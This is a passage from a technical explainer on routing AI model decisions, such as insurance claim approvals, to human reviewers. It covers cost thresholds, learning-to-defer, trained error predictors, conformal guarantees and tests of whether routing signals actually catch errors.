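To work out which claims are worth a reviewer's time, the insurer needs to know the probability that each decision is wrong, what a review costs, what a wrong decision costs, and how often reviewers are wrong.

### The cost rule

Let $e$ be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, $c$ the cost of a review, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision, and $r$ the share of reviewed claims that the reviewer gets wrong. A decision that takes effect without review has an expected cost of $eL$. A review costs $c$, and the reviewer's own mistakes add $rL$. Review is therefore cheaper when

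$$eL > c + rL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e > \frac{c}{L} + r .$$

Suppose a review costs 4, a wrong decision costs 50 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. The threshold is 4/50 + 0.05 = 0.13, so a person should check any decision with more than a 13% chance of being wrong. If the reviewers are wrong on 20% of the hard cases, the threshold for those cases rises to 0.28.

This rule extends Chow's. In the cost version of Chow's model, described in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of rejection. That version has no $r$ because it assumes that whoever takes over is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves the same result for a language model working for a person. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the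 lowest-cost threshold on the probability of being right is $1 - c/L$. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the second decider's mistakes, but it studies a junior AI agent that hands its task to a senior agent rather than to a person. Once the junior agent has finished its work, the threshold is $q - c/L$, where $q$ is the senior agent's chance of success. For the insurer, $q = 0.95$ gives a threshold of 0.87 on the probability of being right, which is equivalent to 0.13 on the probability of being wrong.

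Among the insurer's 1,000 old claims, the model was wrong on 60% of those with a stated probability below 0.50, 42% of those between 0.50 and 0.70, 20% of those between 0.70 and 0.90, and 5% of the rest. The burst-pipe claim, at 0.60, is in the second group and goes to a reviewer under either threshold. The table gives the total cost of reviewing all claims below a given stated probability.

| Claims reviewed | Number | Total cost if reviewers are wrong on 5% | Total cost if they are wrong on 20% |
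|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Below 0.50 | 40 | 6,560 | 6,860 |
| Below 0.70 | 150 | 4,975 | 6,100 |
| Below 0.90 | 400 | 4,100 | 7,100 |

With good reviewers, the insurer should check 400 claims. With the weaker reviewers, it should check only 150, because the next band has an error rate of 20%, which they would not lower. Checking all 1,000 claims would cost 6,500 even with the good reviewers.

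The probabilities only have to be accurate near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.80, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors in the probabilities near the threshold can be expensive. The overconfident model in the calibration example gave 200 claims a probability of about 0.90 and was wrong on 30% of them. That probability implies a 0.10 chance of error, so all 200 decisions would take effect without review. Reviewing them would have saved 8.5 per claim, or 1,700 in total.

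### Reviewers find some claims hard too

Reviewers make more mistakes on some claims than on others. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong on a theft claim without receipts, and reviewers get 35% of such claims wrong. The threshold for that claim is 0.08 + 0.35 = 0.43, so a review isn't worth its cost. Now suppose the model has a 25% chance of being wrong on a water claim, and reviewers get only 2% of such claims wrong. The threshold is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, so a person should review the water claim, even though the model is more likely to be wrong on the theft claim.

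Research on learning to defer addresses this problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the field as the study of systems that either decide a case or delegate it to a human expert. In the post-hoc version, the model stays fixed and a separate rule is trained to pick which cases go to a human, which suits an insurer that can't retrain its model. The training data must show how well both the reviewers and the model perform. The insurer could collect this data by having reviewers decide a few hundred old claims whose correct decisions it already knows, then estimate $r$ for each broad type of claim.

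### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

So far every mistake has cost 50. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 200, because the customer doesn't get money the insurer owes, while a wrong payment still costs 50. The threshold for payments stays at 0.13, but the threshold for refusals falls to 4/200 + 0.05 = 0.07. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes on proposed refusals are also wrong refusals. If they were all wrong payments, the refusal threshold would be (4 + 0.05 × 50)/200, or about 0.03.

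Unequal costs can also make a less probable answer cheaper to act on. If "refuse" has a calibrated probability of 0.70 and "pay" has 0.30, refusing has an expected cost of 0.30 × 200 = 60 and paying only 0.70 × 50 = 35. A review has an expected cost of at most 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 14, including the reviewer's mistakes, so sending the case to a reviewer is the insurer's cheapest option.

Setting a separate threshold for each answer can also help when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Chow's single threshold can do badly in that case, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports better results with one threshold per class on satellite and aerial images. An insurer that can't put a price on a wrong refusal could follow *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which limits the share of each class that the system may reject. It could, for example, send reviewers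 up to 40% of refusals and 10% of payments, and look for the thresholds that give the lowest error rate within those limits.

### A fixed number of reviews a day

The cost rule selects 400 claims for review, but the insurer may have enough reviewers for only 150. The insurer should then rank claims by the expected loss that a review avoids, $(e - r)L$, divided by review time if some reviews take longer than others. Four invented claims show how much this can change the order.

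| Claim and proposed decision | Chance model is wrong | Chance reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Minutes | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft without receipts, pay | 0.55 | 0.40 | 50 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Burst pipe, pay | 0.42 | 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 18.5 | 1.85 |
| Subsidence, refuse | 0.30 | 0.10 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Storm damage, refuse | 0.15 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |

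A reviewer with 20 minutes who picks the claims most likely to be wrong would check the theft and the burst pipe, avoiding an expected loss of 26. Checking the storm damage and the burst pipe instead would avoid an expected loss of 38.5. Ranking by loss avoided per minute doesn't always find the best combination, because a reviewer can't do half a review, but it comes close when each review is short compared with the working day.

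Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking. They multiplied the estimated risk of an error by its impact and by how easily someone could correct it, then divided by the cost of review. Their benchmark had 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, and they allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone caught about 142 wrong answers, of which about 43 could be corrected directly from the evidence. The new ranking caught 144, of which about 102 could be corrected this way.

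That is a large gain on their measure, but no people took part, and each kind of error had a fixed score for how easy it was to correct. The measure also doesn't count the benefit of stopping an error that the reviewer can't immediately fix. The new ranking left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence, and it did worse than ranking by risk on a measure that weights errors by severity. An insurer that copied it would have its reviewers correct mistyped amounts and miss wrongly refused claims that take an hour to sort out, although stopping a wrong refusal has value even if the final decision has to wait.

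*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of sending a case to a person as a fixed labour cost plus a delay cost that rises faster as the queue gets longer. If a long queue adds 6 to the cost of each review, the insurer's threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.25. A decision with a 20% chance of error would then go to a person on a quiet day but take effect without review on a busy one. Always checking the 150 highest-ranked claims can also treat similar claims differently from day to day, because the cut-off depends on that day's claims. If that difference is hard to justify to customers, the insurer can keep the threshold for refusals fixed and vary only the threshold for payments.

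### Combining the signals

The insurer may have several signals for each claim: the model's probabilities, the retained mass, the verifier's answer and perhaps the result of rotating the options. The simplest rule is to review a claim if any signal crosses its threshold. This catches more errors than using one signal, but also raises more false alarms. If three independent signals each flag 10% of correct decisions, together they flag 27%. If the signals nearly always flag the same decisions, as margin and entropy do, the extra ones add few false alarms but also catch few more errors.

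The cost rule can also be used to decide whether a signal should trigger review on its own. In the earlier example, the verifier disputed 30 of the 600 decisions with a stated probability of 0.90 or more, and 12 of those 30 were wrong, an error rate of 0.40 that is far above the rule's threshold of 0.13. Reviewing these 30 as well as the 400 decisions below 0.90 lowers the total cost from 4,100 to 3,695. The test should count only the decisions that a new signal adds to the existing reviews, because the error rate over all the decisions it flags includes errors that reviewers would have caught anyway.

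A weighted score can catch claims that look slightly doubtful on several signals without crossing any one threshold. The insurer could average the two models' probabilities for "pay" on the burst-pipe claim, 0.60 and 0.20, to get 0.40. But if the insurer chooses the weights by hand, it can count the same evidence several times. Giving equal weight to the maximum probability, the margin, the entropy and the verifier's answer would give three quarters of the weight to the first model's probabilities. The insurer would also have to calibrate the score before using it as the probability that a decision is right.

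Since calibration needs labelled claims anyway, the insurer can use them to choose the weights too. A trained error predictor extends Platt scaling to several signals $s_1, s_2, \dots$ by fitting

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(a + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \dots)$$

to whether each old decision was right. The insurer can compare the result directly with the cost threshold after checking it on further claims. With only 150 known errors, it should keep the number of signals small, or the weights will partly fit chance.

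### A trained predictor for content moderation

Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Zefr, ran the most detailed test of this approach for human review. Their models decided whether a post or video fell under a given category of harmful or sensitive content. A model could answer yes or no, or give one code if the evidence was inconclusive and another if the category's definition was inconclusive. It also gave its confidence as a number up to 100 and as one of five bands, from very low to very high.

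Their combined score comes from a ridge classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer was right. When the model gave an inconclusive answer, they asked again and allowed only yes or no, to see whether it would have been right. The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. It penalises large weights so that closely related signals, such as the entropy and margin of the top five tokens, don't get extreme weights that cancel out. Platt scaling or isotonic regression then turned the sum into a probability.

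The text dataset, from OpenAI, has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each pair of text and label counts as a separate decision. The other dataset has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, about injury and military conflict, drugs and alcohol, or children's content. The tests used about 900 decisions on texts and 300 on videos. Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of wrong decisions at 135 for texts and 45 for videos, so the 15% error rate is partly their choice. An error predictor trained on such a sample would need recalibrating wherever the real error rate is different.

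They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers that the business would lose. Harm to people who see the content, or whose posts a moderator wrongly removes, counts only if it costs the company business. On these estimates a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. Their total cost is

$$C = c_{\text{mis}} M + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}}) K + c_{\text{rev}} F,$$

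where $c_{\text{mis}}$ and $c_{\text{rev}}$ are the costs of an error and a review, $M$ is the number of errors missed, $K$ the number caught, and $F$ the number of correct decisions that went to a reviewer.

This formula counts each caught error twice. Catching an error removes it from $M$, which already lowers $C$ by $c_{\text{mis}}$, and the middle term then subtracts $c_{\text{mis}}$ again. Bachar and colleagues call $C$ a cost relative to always trusting the model, but a relative cost would not include missed errors, because always trusting the model misses them too. A total cost would include missed errors but subtract nothing for caught ones.

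The double counting halves the threshold. Under their formula, trusting a decision with error probability $e$ costs $e\,c_{\text{mis}}$, and reviewing it costs $c_{\text{rev}} - e\,c_{\text{mis}}$, so review appears to cost less when $e$ exceeds $c_{\text{rev}}/(2c_{\text{mis}})$, or 0.32. Counting the avoided error only once gives a threshold of $c_{\text{rev}}/c_{\text{mis}}$, or 0.64, if reviewers are always right.

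The published figures contain enough information to remove the extra credit. Always trusting the model costs \$127 for 135 errors, or about \$0.94 per error, which makes a review about \$0.60. The table gives the results on texts, with the figure for the cheapest single signal before the arrow and the figure for the trained predictor after it. (The AUROC before the arrow is the highest for any single signal.)

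| Model | AUROC | Decisions reviewed | Published cost | Cost without the extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 → 0.935 | 331 → 148 | \$132 → \$38 | \$229 → \$127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 → 0.906 | 275 → 151 | \$74 → \$51 | \$183 → \$134 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 → 0.917 | 258 → 212 | \$69 → \$45 | \$176 → \$150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 → 0.876 | 315 → 227 | \$122 → \$77 | \$219 → \$170 |
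| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 → 0.898 | 248 → 162 | \$74 → \$41 | \$175 → \$133 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 → 0.863 | 297 → 238 | \$97 → \$69 | \$201 → \$170 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.900 → 0.921 | 84 → 205 | \$98 → \$56 | \$138 → \$153 |

The trained predictor still beats the single signals for six of the seven models, but it isn't cheaper than the \$127 of always trusting the model for any of them. On the videos, the same correction leaves no clear saving over always trusting the model for any of the nine models. Selective review might still save money at these prices, because Bachar and colleagues chose their thresholds to minimise cost under the faulty formula. A threshold chosen with the consistent formula would send fewer cases to reviewers.

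Bachar and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for cost ratios from 0.4 to 0.9. But in the extended version of the paper, they give costs of 78, 38 and 178 for GPT-4o mini at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9. The threshold was fixed, so a higher review cost can only raise the total, and the drop from 78 to 38 means something is wrong with that check.

The predictor looks much better at the insurer's prices, where a review costs 8% as much as an error. The published figures imply that the predictor's 148 reviews for GPT-4o mini caught about 95 of the 135 errors, while the 331 reviews chosen by the margin caught about 103. If a review costs 4, an error costs 50 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the total cost would be 6,750 without review, about 3,700 with the margin and about 3,000 with the trained predictor.

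To see which signals mattered, Bachar and colleagues retrained the predictor, leaving out one group of signals at a time. For most models, removing the token probabilities raised the cost on texts the most. Removing the stated confidence raised it by roughly 5 to 15%. The markers for inconclusive answers made a visible difference for two of the Gemini models. All of these costs come from the same formula, so the ranking of the signals is more reliable than the size of each effect.

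All of these results come from prompts that did not ask for reasoning. Bachar and colleagues also ran prompts that asked for exactly three steps of reasoning, but left those results out because the prompts harmed calibration, as noted earlier. They advise against such prompts for this task.

### Where a case should go

A probability of error does not indicate who could settle the case. If the photographs of the burst pipe are missing, a reviewer with the same file may do no better than the model. If the policy does not say whether a slow leak counts as a burst, two reviewers may reach different but defensible decisions on identical claims.

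Bachar and colleagues used two inconclusive codes meant to separate such cases. They propose sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using cases that the definition does not cover to update the guidelines. At the insurer, a senior claims handler would get the file without photographs, and whoever is responsible for the policy wording would get the question about slow leaks. The answer could settle every later claim of the same kind, but a reviewer would still have to decide this customer's claim in the meantime.

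Bachar and colleagues did not test whether these destinations led to better decisions, and a model can misidentify the source of its uncertainty. They treat missing evidence as uncertainty that can't be reduced, but a customer can often supply a missing photograph. The insurer's model can already request documents, so the insurer should use the two codes only where asking the customer would not help.

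*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal way to choose where to send a decision. It splits the expected loss into a part that a better decider could remove and a part that nobody could. Suppose the model gives "pay" and "refuse" a probability of 0.50 each on a group of claims. The experts might all agree on each claim, with half of the claims to be paid and half refused. An expert could then remove all of the doubt. Or the experts might be evenly split on every claim, in which case passing it to one of them gains nothing.

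One label per claim can't distinguish these two worlds, because half of the labels are "pay" in both. Two independent labels can, since the two experts always agree in one world and disagree half the time in the other. Peale and colleagues collect several labels per case, group the cases by predicted answer and confidence, and estimate both parts of the loss in each group. With $I$ for the irreducible part, $R$ for the reducible part, $\alpha$ for the cost of passing the case on and $\beta$ for the cost of abstaining, the router picks the cheapest of three actions:

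$$\text{use the model's answer: } I + R, \qquad \text{pass it on: } I + \alpha, \qquad \text{abstain: } \beta .$$

On artificial data, this clearly beat ranking by total uncertainty. On one set of images and two sets of sentence pairs, the gain mostly disappeared once the model was calibrated, because cases with more of one kind of uncertainty also tended to have more of the other. The reviewer was simulated using the exact distribution of human labels, which made it better than any single human reviewer could be.

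The insurer probably doesn't need the full method to decide which claims to review. But having two people independently decide the same sample of 200 claims would cost little and would show which kinds of claim experts disagree about. For those kinds, a clearer rule would help more than another reviewer.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that kept the error rate under 5% on old claims may have done so partly by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure that allows for this. Their models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and "escalate" in their title means passing a case to a stronger model, not to a person. But the procedure works for any decision with a confidence score:

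1. Choose a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ that the procedure fails. The insurer might take 5% and 10%.
2. Start from a strict threshold, and count the labelled decisions above it and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability $\delta$.
4. If the bound is at most $\alpha$, try a slightly lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

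Even if the insurer observes no errors, it needs 45 decisions to bring the bound under 5%, so the strictest threshold has to leave at least that many. Suppose the insurer tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Decisions above it | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 450 | 14 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 6.3% |

The procedure chooses 0.95, although the error rate at 0.90 was within the limit in the sample. Because the insurer tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it doesn't need a stricter bound to compensate for testing several. At the earlier prices, and with reviewers wrong 5% of the time, 0.95 costs 4,275 in total, compared with 4,100 for 0.90. The insurer pays the extra 175 for a limit on the error rate, which the cost rule doesn't provide.

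Jung and colleagues tested this on human preferences between summaries, with 500 labelled cases for calibration, a target of 90% agreement with people and $\delta = 0.1$. Their method used a cascade of three models, with Mistral 7B first and GPT-4 Turbo last. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target in 90.8% of runs and decided 55.7% of cases. When they used GPT-4 Turbo alone and picked the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration cases, without the upper bound, it met the target on new cases in only 47.5% of runs. When they instead trusted its stated probabilities and set the threshold at 0.90, it met the target in 42.0% of runs.

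The guarantee does not require a calibrated score, but a score that is bad at separating errors from correct decisions will leave few decisions above the threshold. Jung and colleagues improved their score by showing the model sample judgments from five people, one person at a time, and averaging the resulting probabilities. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC on one dataset from 0.64 to 0.72. The insurer could try the same with past decisions by five of its claims handlers.

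Conformal prediction instead gives each claim a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which questions to pass to a reasoning model, again not to a person. The method scores each labelled case as one minus the model's probability for the correct answer. With $n$ cases and an error rate of $\alpha$, it sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff. The set for a new case contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

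With 1,000 claims and $\alpha = 0.10$, the insurer takes the 901st lowest score. If that score is 0.65, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. The burst-pipe claim gets both "pay" and "refuse", so it goes to a person. A claim with a probability of 0.80 for "pay" gets only that answer, so the payment takes effect.

The 90% guarantee applies to all claims together, so the error rate among claims with a single answer can exceed 10%. Suppose 800 of 1,000 new claims get one answer. The guarantee allows the correct answer to be missing from about 100 of the 1,000 sets, and all 100 could be among those 800, for an error rate of 12.5%. The procedure from Jung and colleagues is a better match for an insurer that wants to limit errors among decisions that take effect.

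Routing cases by set size also does not clearly beat a plain threshold. With one pair of Qwen models on elementary mathematics, CP-Router got 92.4% of questions right and used 22.8% fewer tokens than the reasoning model alone. Sending the reasoning model every question with a top probability below 0.70 got 92.1% right and used 20.8% fewer tokens. Su and colleagues choose $\alpha$ automatically to spread the set sizes on the test questions, but an insurer that wants a particular guarantee has to fix $\alpha$ beforehand.

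Like the guarantee from Geifman and El-Yaniv, both of these assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. They hold on average over that distribution, so the error rate for theft claims alone can be well above the limit. Using the threshold can also break the assumption. Once customers learn that the insurer pays clearly worded claims without review, dishonest customers have a reason to word theirs clearly enough for the model to approve. The labelled claims were written before customers knew this, so the bound computed from them would not cover the new ones.

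## Checking that the routing catches errors

A threshold that worked on old claims may fail on new ones, so the insurer must test its routing before release and keep testing it afterwards. The insurer must first decide what reviewers should find, because a signal that works well for one kind of claim can be useless for another.

### Four targets

The obvious target is any wrong decision. The insurer could instead look for wrong decisions that a reviewer would correct, wrong decisions that are costly, or claims on which experts disagree. Four invented claims show how these targets differ.

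| Proposed decision | Wrong? | Would a reviewer correct it? | Cost of an error | Would experts disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a slow leak that the policy clearly excludes | Yes | Yes | 50 | No |
| Pay for a stolen bicycle that the customer never owned | Yes | No, the file gives no hint of it | 50 | No |
| Refuse a storm claim because the model misread the date | Yes | Yes | 200 | No |
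| Refuse a leak that the policy wording leaves open | Unclear | Unclear | 200 | Yes |

Flagging the bicycle claim catches an error, but reviewing it would achieve nothing. The storm claim should come first if the insurer mainly wants to avoid expensive mistakes, but only the last claim needs review if the aim is to have people settle unclear wording.

Reviewers' ability to correct the errors should be measured separately. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that on cases where the AI had low confidence, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. The AI was wrong on most of these cases, so its low confidence was justified, but handing them to unaided people would have made the results worse. Assistance based on the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, not because they overrode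 the AI's errors.

The insurer also has to decide who judges what is correct. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined software fixes written by AI agents. All of the fixes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them. Checking a model against an insurer's archive can be misleading in a similar way. If a claims handler wrongly paid an old claim and the model also pays it, the model's decision matches the archive and is counted as right, so a signal that flags the claim looks like a false alarm.

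Some studies measure stability, which does not require knowing the correct answers. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* used 300 synthetic credit applications and measured how often decisions flipped when the applications were altered. Routing by the model's stated uncertainty produced 69% fewer flips than simple rules at similar review rates. This result does not show how many errors reviewers would have caught, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

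### Disagreement and cost need different signals

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared two of these targets on 142,658 online comments. Several people had rated each comment, and the share who called it toxic was known. Yadav tested an unnamed commercial model that, like Jev, returns probabilities instead of text.

The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One asked whether the comment was toxic, six asked about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. Yadav then compared two signals of doubt:

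- The model's own confidence, measured by how close its probability for "toxic" was to 0.5.
- The spread across sub-questions, which is the average entropy of the answers about the six kinds of toxicity.

The model's own confidence was no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most (AUROC 0.46). Its confidence was often very high on sarcastic comments that divided the raters. The spread across sub-questions reached an AUROC of 0.75.

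The order reversed when the target was cost. Yadav set the cost of leaving a toxic comment up at 5, the cost of removing a harmless one at 1, and the cost of a human review at 0.5. If a share $p$ of raters called a comment toxic, the expected costs are

$$\text{leave up: } 5p, \qquad \text{remove: } 1 - p, \qquad \text{review: } 0.5 .$$

When the raters split evenly, a review saves nothing, because removing the comment costs 0.5, the same as a review. Reviews save the most on comments that one rater in six calls toxic. Leaving such a comment up costs 0.83, and so does removing it, so a review saves 0.33, even though five in six raters agree that the comment isn't toxic.

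Yadav summarised the results as a cost averaged over all possible amounts of review.

| How comments are chosen for review | Average cost |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.546 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.542 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.504 |
| Perfect choice | 0.417 |

Routing by the model's own confidence achieved about a third of the possible saving, while routing by the spread achieved almost none. Yadav shows that the confidence signal worked largely by coincidence. The model was so overconfident that when it gave a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is close to the one in six at which review saves most. After recalibration, choosing the comments closest to 0.5 did worse than choosing at random (0.554). Ranking the recalibrated comments by expected cost, as the insurer's cost rule does, gave 0.505. An insurer with calibrated probabilities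 should therefore rank by expected cost rather than by closeness to 0.5.

The sub-questions also had limited success. The spread had an AUROC of only 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech, and the same AUROC on the first dataset across the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets. The method seems to work when the sub-questions match the reasons people disagree. The insurer could ask its model separately whether the damage was sudden, whether the home was occupied and whether the policy covers the pipe. But it would have to test the spread on claims that several experts had decided independently.

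Both of Yadav's targets come from the same ratings, and the calculation assumes that a review always resolves the case. The results therefore show that the two targets need different signals, but not how much a real moderation team would save.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to state a confidence that matches the split among people (*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*). If three of five people call a text offensive, the model should answer "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. An insurer that used this confidence to find errors would flag contested claims and could miss clear mistakes.

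### Comparing a signal with simpler rules

A signal can have a high AUROC and still add nothing to what the insurer could learn without extra work. Pishehvar and colleagues found this in their own results. They tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much a small model's repeated answers vary in meaning, could identify that model's errors. They passed cases from the small model to a larger one rather than to a person.

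Semantic entropy, computed from a small model's ten answers to each of 96 artificial arithmetic problems, had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A short rule that ranked the problems by the number of digits and operations in the question had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83. The difficulty of each problem depended only on those two counts, so the model's ten answers added no useful information.

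On 250 problems from GSM8K, semantic entropy reached a similar AUROC of 0.87, but token confidence and difficulty each reached only 0.65. Difficulty was the number of calculations in the reference solution, so semantic entropy beat a rule that used information a router would not have in advance. Without the comparison, the two results would have looked equally good.

An insurer's equivalent of difficulty might be the amount claimed, the type of claim or the number of missing documents. The insurer could have a person review all theft claims and all claims above a certain amount, without using probabilities. The routing has to catch more errors than such a rule does with the same number of reviews.

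The routing also has to beat choosing at random. When Pishehvar and colleagues passed 56% of the GSM8K problems to the larger model, accuracy was 52.8% when they chose the problems by semantic entropy and 43.5% when they chose at random. Semantic entropy accounts for only that difference of about 9 points. The rest of the improvement comes from using the larger model more often.

The table applies these comparisons to the insurer's 1,000 old claims. The simple rule's result is invented, and reviewers get 5% of claims wrong.

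| Claims that a person reviews | Wrong decisions among them | Wrong decisions left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 |
| 150 chosen at random | 23 | 135 |
| 150 chosen by a simple rule | 55 | 103 |
| 150 with the lowest probabilities | 70 | 88 |
| 150 chosen perfectly | 150 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 50 |

Selecting cases by probability finds 47 more errors than selecting them at random, but only 15 more than using the simple rule. If the rule had found 68 errors, the insurer could have skipped extracting probabilities.

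The perfect choice shows how much routing could gain. Pishehvar and colleagues use "oracle headroom" to mean how much a perfect router improves on always using the larger model. It was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the artificial arithmetic, where the small model was rarely right on a problem that the larger one got wrong, so no signal could have improved much on always using the larger model. The insurer in this example has plenty of headroom. Reviewing everything exposes 850 correct decisions to the reviewers' mistakes, so a perfect choice of what to review leaves far fewer errors.

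The headroom disappears if the reviewers can't correct the errors. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, Pishehvar and colleagues found that both models were wrong on 72% of a small test sample because neither knew the answer. If the insurer's reviewers could correct only 30 of the model's 150 errors, even perfect routing would leave at least 120. Improving the files would then help the insurer more than improving the routing. Before it tests any signal, the insurer can check how many errors its reviewers can correct by giving them a sample of the model's known errors mixed with correct decisions.

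The choice of target also affected the scores on GSM8K. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for finding the small model's errors but 0.73 for finding those the larger model would fix. Both models often failed on the hardest problems, and a signal based only on the small model's answers can't easily distinguish those problems from ones the larger model can solve. An insurer that uses its model's probabilities should expect a similar drop when it counts only the errors its reviewers correct.

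### The cost of the signal and the size of the test

Repeated sampling costs money on every case, including those that nobody reviews. If a small-model answer costs 1, a large-model answer costs $\gamma$, and the system takes $k$ samples and passes on a share $r$ of cases, routing is cheaper than always using the larger model only when

$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r} .$$

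With ten samples per problem and 56% of cases passed on, routing costs less than always using the larger model only if the larger model costs more than about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated this ratio at 12, based on the models' sizes. Measured in units of one small-model sample, routing therefore cost 16.7 per problem, compared with 12 for always using the larger model. Taking five samples instead reduced the cost of routing to 11.6, with almost the same AUROC.

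The same condition is easy to meet here because human reviews are so much more expensive. If a chain of reasoning costs 0.01 and a review costs 4, one review costs as much as 400 chains. A better test is to compare sampling with spending the same money on more reviews. Sampling ten chains for each of 1,000 claims costs 100, which would pay for 25 more reviews. Among claims with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, those reviews would find about five errors, so sampling is the better use of the money only if it finds more than five additional errors.

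The test also needs enough cases. In a pilot with 15 arithmetic problems, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 for finding the small model's errors, but with 96 problems it fell to 0.43. Even with 96 problems, drawing new samples for the same problems changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04, so a smaller difference than that is not a good reason for the insurer to choose one signal over another.

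Mistakes in grading can also spoil the test. On PopQA, Pishehvar and colleagues' software graded only the last sentence of each reply, but the answer was often in an earlier one. Correcting this raised the larger model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%. The mistake had made the models look weak without causing a crash, so someone should read a few dozen of the answers marked wrong before the insurer trusts the results.

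### How useful one model's own confidence is

Recent studies disagree about whether a trained error predictor is better than the model's token probabilities.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions. The classifier did not see the answer, only the question. Low-confidence cases would go to a larger model, not to a person. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the log-probability was clearly better for one of three small models (an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.66) and about equal for the other two. On TriviaQA, without retraining, the classifier's average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.55, close to chance, while the log-probability's rose from 0.68 to 0.78. The classifier had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro questions were easy, which helped little with other questions.

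The log-probability matched or beat the classifier, but neither was much better than random selection for routing on MMLU-Pro. The small models were right on 35.8% of questions on average and the larger model on 78.7%. Sending the larger model the 40% of questions where the small models' answers had the lowest log-probabilities raised accuracy to 55.8%, but sending it a random 40% would have raised accuracy to about 53.0%. Since the small models got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong, almost any selection would have contained many errors.

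Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, got the opposite result with a different kind of predictor. They trained a simple linear classifier on the model's hidden representation after the model had written its answer. On 10,705 answers from a small Gemma model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the log-probability of the answer. The gap was much larger at a practical threshold. If 95% of the answers that take effect had to be right, 62% could skip review using the classifier, compared with only 15% using the log-probability. On six other datasets, with thresholds reset to reach the same 95%, these shares fell to 21% and 0.3%.

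The two studies are compatible. Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on the same labels (about 75,000) using only the text of the question, passage and answer. These had an AUROC of 0.80, no better than the log-probability, so the advantage seems to come from reading the model's internal state and not just from training on labels. An insurer that uses a commercial API usually can't read that state. The experiments also used one model with 2 billion parameters, mostly on questions whose answers appear in a given passage, so they are weak evidence about a large model that decides claims.

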